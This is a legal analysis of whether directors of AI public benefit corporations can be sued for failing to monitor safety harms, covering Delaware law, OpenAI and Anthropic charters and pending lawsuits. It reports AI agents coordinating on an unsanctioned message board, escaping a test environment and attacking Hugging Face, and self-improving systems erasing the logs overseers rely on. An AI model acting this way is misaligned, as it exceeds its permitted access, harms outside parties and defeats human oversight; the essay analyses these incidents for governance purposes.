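An injunction suits this kind of harm better because it is meant to change what the board does. A judge might order the chatbot company's directors to set up a system for learning of serious injuries and to discuss the reports every quarter. A judge would be much less likely to order the company to withdraw the chatbot, since that would mean striking the balance that Section 365(a) leaves to the board.

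The plaintiff would usually have to show that money could not repair the harm. Ruined health easily meets that test, but the defendants would point out that the harm was to users, and that neither the stockholder nor the company was hurt. The stockholder would need to persuade the judge that a PBC's interests include the ones in its charter. Judges also dislike orders they would have to supervise for years, which may be why changes such as Boeing's agreement to put people with safety expertise on its board have tended to come from settlements.

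The directors could end a case like this quickly by commissioning a study of the injuries, discussing it, and holding an informed vote, which the safe harbor would probably protect. The plaintiff would then lose the lawsuit but would have forced the board to do what it had refused to do, which might be a good outcome for a stockholder who cares about the users.

Delaware courts can order a company to pay a plaintiff's lawyers for a benefit the suit produced, even if it won no damages. Facebook paid $68 million under this rule, as the Delaware Supreme Court described, after it abandoned the plan its stockholders were suing over, although they had won no judgment. That benefit went to stockholders, however. It is unclear how much a court would award for protecting a chatbot's users, and lawyers who work on contingency will consider that before taking the case.

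A judge would have to do less to issue a declaration, which states what the law requires without ordering anyone to do anything. If a court declared that PBC directors must make a good-faith effort to learn of serious harm, the directors in that case would pay nothing, but later boards could no longer plead ignorance of the duty. The plaintiff would need a live dispute, such as one with directors who had openly refused to gather the information, because courts don't answer hypothetical questions.

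### The attorney general and other enforcers

The subchapter on PBCs gives Delaware's attorney general no enforcement role. Read literally, Section 367 prevents the attorney general from suing to enforce the balancing requirement, because the state owns no shares in the company.

The attorney general does have general powers, including the power under Section 284 of the corporation statute to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for abusing, misusing or not using its corporate powers. A PBC whose stated purpose had become an outright fraud might qualify. For a board that failed to track injuries, revocation would be far out of proportion, since it would destroy the company, its employees' jobs and its customers' service. The attorney general can also enforce consumer protection law against companies that deceive the public, and supervise charities. The power over charities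 gave the office a say in the restructuring of OpenAI, which has a nonprofit parent, but most PBCs don't have one.

States that follow the Model Act allow a lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding for claims that a company failed to pursue its public benefit or that its directors failed to meet their duties. The company can bring one, as can a holder of 2% of a class of its shares, an owner of 5% of its parent company, or a single director. A director's right to sue matters for monitoring because a director who had asked the board for injury figures and been outvoted would know exactly what the other directors had refused to look at, without having to reconstruct it from minutes.

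The Model Act also lets a company's articles or bylaws name additional people who may sue. A chatbot company could give that right to a patients' association. A Delaware company probably could not do the same, because Sections 365(c) and 366(c) expressly allow a charter to change their rules, but Section 367 contains no such permission. Even the Model Act doesn't give injured people a right to sue on their own, and it generally excludes money damages for a failure to create a public benefit, so the remedy is a court order.

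### Suing the companies under other laws

People outside the company have so far used laws unrelated to its corporate form. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

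The plaintiffs are suing under California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on an anonymous website, lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The plaintiffs also allege a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of the community. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely partly on warnings from the companies' own leaders.

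This theory avoids most of the obstacles in Delaware. The nonprofits don't need to own stock, ask a board's permission or prove that any director acted in bad faith. They must have lost money or property themselves, and they say they did so by diverting resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. Private plaintiffs can get injunctions and the return of money under the California law, but not damages, so it doesn't matter that the companies have suffered no loss.

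The plaintiffs instead have to prove that the companies' conduct is unlawful, unfair or a nuisance, and persuade a judge to halt much of an industry. That would be a far broader order than one requiring a single board to read reports about injuries. Google and Meta are not PBCs, so the case can't depend on a named benefit. A plaintiff suing a PBC might argue that a breach of Section 365(a) is the "unlawful" practice, but the defendants would answer that Delaware law governs a Delaware board and allows only qualifying stockholders to enforce the balancing requirement. No ruling in the case has been found.

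State officials have more conventional claims. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's consumer protection statute, alleging that the company misrepresented how safe ChatGPT is and that the product harmed children. The complaint also names Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a defendant, alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that this request was still pending in mid-November, and that after the filing OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and limits on self-improving models.

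These suits could also make a Delaware claim easier to bring. If a court finds that a practice breaks consumer protection law, stockholders can bring an ordinary oversight claim against directors who later ignore the finding. If the court also imposes a penalty, the company has a loss that stockholders can try to recover on its behalf.

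## Applying the argument to AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs OpenAI's business, both promise in their charters to benefit humanity. The balancing requirement applies to their directors as it does to the filter company's. But the two charters word the promise differently, and OpenAI's adds a rule about safety decisions that may restrict directors more than the balancing requirement does.

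### What the two charters promise

Anthropic's charter gives its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the company's prospectus. The original 2021 charter gave it as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that version among copies Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware. The reference to the long term was in place by 2023, when the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance published *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

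OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, has the same mission as the nonprofit that controls it, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the mission from the nonprofit's founding document. Not For Private Gain later reported that OpenAI Group's charter names the mission as its public benefit.

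Neither phrase contains the word "safe". The phrase in the founding document of OpenAI's nonprofit lacked "safely" even before the restructuring, so The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) must refer to some other statement of the mission. Removing the word from that statement does not change what OpenAI's directors have to weigh.

Safety has to be read into the other words. "Responsible" describes how Anthropic should work, and "maintenance" suggests that its responsibility continues after it releases a model. A board could hardly claim to be maintaining a chatbot responsibly if it didn't know what the chatbot was telling people. "Ensure" is a stronger verb, but in OpenAI's charter it applies to AGI and to humanity as a whole. If the chatbot company from the earlier example had OpenAI's wording, its lawyers could argue that a chatbot isn't AGI, or that it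 helps far more people than it hurts. Neither argument would work if a model helped someone start an epidemic, because that harm would defeat the benefit described in either charter. For smaller injuries, a plaintiff would do better to rely on the interests of the people the company materially affects.

Both promises are hard to measure. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, worries that people in Silicon Valley who believe their work is good for humanity might not ask the right questions. A board that failed to ask them for that reason would be careless but probably not disloyal, since it wouldn't know it was missing anything.

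A company can also withdraw its commitment to public benefit. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, now part of SpaceX, gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024.

A stockholder thinking of suing either company would also check its charter for an exculpation clause and an opt-out from Section 365(c), which limits damages for failing to balance. Whether either charter contains these clauses is unconfirmed. Exculpation clauses are common, opt-outs are probably rare, and California's agreement with OpenAI does not require an opt-out, so the safest assumption is that both boards have the usual protection from damages.

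### OpenAI's rule on safety decisions

Because a charity controlled its business, OpenAI could carry out its 2025 restructuring only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that OpenAI Group's charter would require directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Not For Private Gain (2026) confirms that the charter contains this clause. State AG Report describes Delaware's version more loosely, as putting public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests. On other issues, directors still balance the mission with stockholders' financial interests and other interests, as The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* explains.

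The clause weakens the best excuse for not monitoring, which is its cost. OpenAI Group's directors may not consider saving money for stockholders when they decide safety questions, so they would have to argue that the money would serve the mission better elsewhere, or that a bankrupt company can't serve the mission at all. Those arguments could be sincere, but the directors would need to know something about the danger before making them.

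The safety clause in OpenAI Group's charter might also let a plaintiff avoid Section 365(c). A stockholder who complains that directors put revenue ahead of safety is not obviously complaining about a failure to balance, since the clause forbids balancing on safety. A court might find that the safe harbor and the ownership threshold in Section 367 don't apply either, because both are tied to the balancing requirement in Section 365(a).

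Section 365(a) makes balancing compulsory, and a charter can't override a compulsory statute, so the directors could argue that the clause is valid only as an instruction about how to strike the balance. Breaking the clause would then still be a failure to balance. Two attorneys general accepted the clause, but no known court has ruled on it. Its scope is also uncertain. The attorneys general count everything the nonprofit's safety committee decides as a safety and security issue, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the term. The clause might not cover a chatbot's medical advice, for example.

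The clause also doesn't expressly require directors to look for dangers. The rest of the memorandum comes closer to requiring this. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and receives all the safety information that board receives. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, while Section 366 requires a report only every two years, and only to stockholders.

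The rule about safety decisions therefore sets firmer limits than balancing does, but the duty to monitor comes mainly from the surrounding terms. California's attorney general, who signed the memorandum with the nonprofit, can take a dispute over those terms to a San Francisco court without owning a share, asking the board's permission or proving that the company lost money. The memorandum doesn't specify a remedy. But the nonprofit's directors also owe duties to the mission and the public under charity law, and failing to oversee the PBC could breach those duties even if no stockholder could sue over it.

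One weakness is that most of the people overseeing the PBC also sit on its board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not serve on the PBC's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain could find only one such director, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, although OpenAI still had until late October to name another.

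### Anthropic's trust and its prospectus

Anthropic's directors have to balance competing interests on every subject, including safety. The company differs from others in how it chooses its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Ortutay explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors, and that other stockholders elect three more in votes the founders control. The trust also nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders will probably control has to agree.

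This arrangement may put people on the board who want to hear about dangers, but it isn't a reporting system. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. A court hearing an oversight claim would ask what the directors did to stay informed, regardless of who elected them.

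The prospectus is more useful as evidence of what directors know. It has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Federal law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a document, so those who signed could not later claim that they had never considered the dangers of advanced AI. But a general warning to investors is not a red flag, because it doesn't point to anything going wrong inside the company.

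In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard's Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call OpenAI's nonprofit directors and Anthropic's trustees "self-appointed mission guardians" who can override profit-seeking investors. They argue that these guardians may do too much and defeat the mission in the process, which worries Fried and Reiter more than the usual fear that guardians will do too little.

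Fried and Reiter's first example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company whose owner, Unilever, had let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli seller's license. Unilever lost billions in market value, then overrode the directors and let the seller keep selling the ice cream permanently. At OpenAI in 2023, the nonprofit's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and about 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors reinstated Altman, and some of the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did little to reduce this risk. They prefer Anthropic's structure because it has a "kill switch", which lets a supermajority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it chose.

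Their critique is a good reason for judges not to tell directors how to respond to a danger. It is a weaker objection to a duty to learn about one, since directors who understand a problem before they act seem less likely to make it worse. The kill switch might discourage directors from asking unwelcome questions, but investors would have trouble organizing a supermajority over a request for test results.

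### A board that never sees the test results

Suppose a listed Delaware PBC names "the safe development of advanced AI" as its public benefit. It has nine independent directors, an exculpation clause and no opt-out from Section 365(c). Its engineers test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The results go to the head of research, and the board has never received them. Assume for now that no law requires the tests.

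Under the first premise, these directors must balance the three interests. The second premise, that balancing requires information about harm, is about as strong here as it can be. The test results are the company's main evidence of whether its AI is safe, so directors who know nothing about them can't weigh safety against the profit from an early release. They may leave the testing to the head of research, but they still need to know the conclusions, because Section 365(a) assigns the balancing to the board.

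Whether the directors acted in bad faith, as the third premise requires, depends on why the results never reached them. If nobody thought to ask, they were only careless, though a judge might doubt that explanation when the company's charter includes the word "safe". Suppose instead that the head of research offered a briefing every quarter. The chair declined in an email to the other directors, saying they would be better off without the results in the minutes, and they all agreed. That would be strong evidence of conscious disregard, at least if the directors understood that balancing required them to know the results.

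The claim probably fails at the fourth premise, that the statute's protections don't excuse the directors. The safe harbor shouldn't protect a decision to stay uninformed, although Cook's wording in *Drakes Landing* gives the directors an argument that it does. But a capability is not illegal, so the duty to ask about it comes from the balancing requirement, and Section 365(c) probably bars damages for neglecting that duty.

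That also defeats the fifth premise, that someone can sue and obtain a remedy. None of the nine directors faces a serious threat of liability, so the board keeps control of the lawsuit. Even if a stockholder got past that obstacle, the company would have no losses to recover. A model that could help make a weapon has not yet hurt anyone, and once it does, it will be too late for a court to order the directors to read the test results.

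If the charter also included OpenAI's clause on safety decisions, the stockholder could argue that the directors refused the briefing to protect the company from lawsuits, a financial interest the clause requires them to ignore. If a court agreed that this was a breach of the charter and not a failure to balance, Section 365(c) would not protect the directors. They might then face enough risk of liability for the suit to continue. The stockholder would still have no loss to prove, but could ask for an order requiring the briefings. For this board, the clause on how to make safety decisions could therefore matter more than the public benefit named in the charter.

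### A board that reads about break-ins and does nothing

Suppose the same company's directors do receive reports. In March they read that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into a supplier's network during a test. In May they read about a second break-in through the same gap in the test environment, and the head of security adds that nobody is working to close it. The minutes of both meetings record no questions or instructions. In July the agents get into a hospital's systems, and the company pays $30 million to settle the hospital's claims.

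The second premise hardly matters now because the board has the information, so the question is whether the directors consciously ignored a red flag. The May report described a specific danger, and the intruders in July used the gap it described, so the warning is closely connected to the harm. The directors also knew that managers were not dealing with the danger. In the second Boeing case, by contrast, managers were working on the problems and the board kept discussing them.

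Much then depends on whether the break-ins were illegal. Federal law forbids intentional access to a computer without permission. In March the company could fairly say that nobody intended the agents to break in. That answer is weaker once the board knows how the agents get out and lets the same tests continue. If the directors knew they were allowing violations, the stockholder has an ordinary oversight claim that neither Section 365(c) nor the ownership threshold should block. The $30 million settlement is a loss to the company, and all nine directors face a real threat of having to pay for it. This claim could well survive a motion to dismiss.

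The claim about the break-ins would survive at an ordinary corporation too. The directors' duty doesn't come from the company's promise of safe AI, though the promise makes it harder for them to claim that they missed the significance of the reports. If a court decided that no law had been broken, the stockholder would have to rely on a claim about business risk or balancing, which would meet the same obstacles that defeated the claim about the test results. The promise therefore helps the stockholder most against the board that never saw the test results, though probably not enough to win, and least against the board that ignored the break-ins.

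### What a red flag might look like

The break-ins in that example resemble real events. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline, largely from OpenAI's own accounts.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that were meant to work separately began using an internal message board |
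| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it was not required |
| July 4 | The agents crashed an internal server, which the company then patched |
| July 7 | The company resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

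Several of these events look like warnings in hindsight, but a red flag has to reach the directors, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told them about the message board or the June 27 finding. Staff who saw the messages in May did not understand their significance at the time, so they may not have thought them worth reporting. Not For Private Gain describes the attack as foreseeable and avoidable. Even if that is right, it shows only that the company was careless, not what any director knew.

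Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. These incidents don't suggest that any board failed in its duties, since a good monitoring system can miss a new kind of accident.

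A director who has read these published accounts now knows that agents can leave a test environment and attack a stranger's computers. A plaintiff would have a much stronger claim if this happened again through a gap that one of the accounts described and the board had never asked whether anyone had closed it. The public record suggests that OpenAI did respond. The company said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation, and it slowed its training of models while it adopted new safeguards.

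### The ordinary claim under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, gives stockholders a simpler route because it is positive law. *The Ungovernable Machine*, an August 2026 post from Stanford Law School, explains the act's main duties. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own controls. They must also send the state periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

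SB 53 changes the case of the board that never saw the test results. If the law covers the company, the company has to assess the dangers and report on them to the state. Directors who never try to find out whether it does are ignoring a legal duty, much as Blue Bell's directors allegedly ignored food safety. The stockholder doesn't need to rely on a named benefit, and the PBC provisions on damages and share ownership should be irrelevant. The same claim would work against the directors of companies that are not PBCs, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet.

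According to a Stanford Law School post, a violation such as a missed report to the state doesn't prove bad faith by itself, and a stockholder should treat it as one fact among others. The post distinguishes between a board whose lawyers never mentioned SB 53, which has a governance problem, and one that heard about the law and ignored it, which also has a problem with bad faith.

SB 53 can also make a company's own promises legally binding. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI faces penalties under the act if it doesn't follow the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026. Breaking a promise in that document could therefore support an ordinary oversight claim. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework provides for halting development if a model reaches a critical level of danger, and it covers models the company uses only internally. The newer framework leaves out the commitment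 to halt development and applies mostly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally.

A company has an obvious reason to keep its binding document narrower than its voluntary one. A duty based on the company's stated public benefit would matter most for promises that appear only in the voluntary document, especially those about unreleased models, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. It would also matter for harms that are serious but not catastrophic, such as a chatbot persuading a few hundred people to stop taking their medicine. SB 53 was not written to address that kind of injury.

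### Why an utter failure is hard to plead

A claim that the board had no reporting system fails if the board made a good-faith effort to have one, and a large AI developer almost certainly has some kind of safety reporting. OpenAI's committee has also used its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for delays to two models and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony.

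The group objects that the committee consists of part-time board members and that there is no public sign of staff dedicated to helping it. These are serious criticisms of how well the system works, but they would do little for a plaintiff claiming that OpenAI Group's board had no system, because Will treated even a flawed system as a system in *Marchner v. Riley*. The plaintiff could object that the committee belongs to the nonprofit and not to the PBC. That is technically true, but nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the PBC's board, and a judge would be reluctant to assume that they disregard what they learned at the nonprofit when they act for the PBC.

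Published frameworks have a similar effect. A board that has approved risk thresholds, assigned people to test against them and asked to hear the results has plainly tried to monitor the risk, even if experts think the thresholds are too high. Outside reviewers make the effort look even more serious. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mowshowitz understands from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it.

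These records can be used against directors later. An auditor who writes that a test environment is insecure has given the board a specific, dated warning, and stockholders may be able to get a copy before they sue. A good reporting system therefore helps protect directors from the claim that they never tried to monitor danger, but it makes it harder for them to say that nobody warned them. They can protect themselves by responding to the warnings they read, which is also what the public would want.

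### Self-improving AI and the first lawsuits

Stanford Law School's post is mainly about AI that rewrites its own code or training methods with little human approval, so that each version is better at improving the next. Such a system can erase the records that managers would need to explain its behavior to the board. The post argues that this is a design choice. Companies turn off permanent logs to improve performance, or let a model deploy its own changes without a second approval, because close monitoring is expensive. In the post's view, that economic reasoning makes the failure deliberate and a claim of bad faith easier to analyze.

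It could just as easily help the directors, since a court could treat the decision as a business judgment, as in *SolarWinds*. The post recognizes the problem and advises company lawyers to present self-improvement to the board as a matter of safety and compliance. It accepts that a missing control is not enough. Its strongest case is a board that approved a particular design without asking for adequate controls, after advisers said the design would make the system impossible to monitor. That board resembles the one in the earlier example that refused the briefings, except that these directors would have made a recorded decision.

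The post doesn't discuss PBC status, but its argument also applies to it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan. If that is right, controlling such systems is central both to how the company expects to make money and to the "responsible development" in its charter. A judge would then have two reasons to think that directors could not have overlooked the subject, but would still have no precedent for holding them liable over a lawful risk.

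According to the post, nobody had yet brought such a case. Lawyers at Akerman found no final Delaware decision applying *Caremark* to AI governance failures, according to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. Bongiorno and her co-authors had reached the same conclusion in May 2026, and no later Delaware decision has been found.

Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a stockholder derivative suit in a California federal court against the board of Google's parent. The plaintiffs allege that directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and recordings of people's voices. They rely on copyright and biometric privacy law, and on the cost to Alphabet of the lawsuits that followed. Alphabet has no named public benefit, so their claims don't depend on one.
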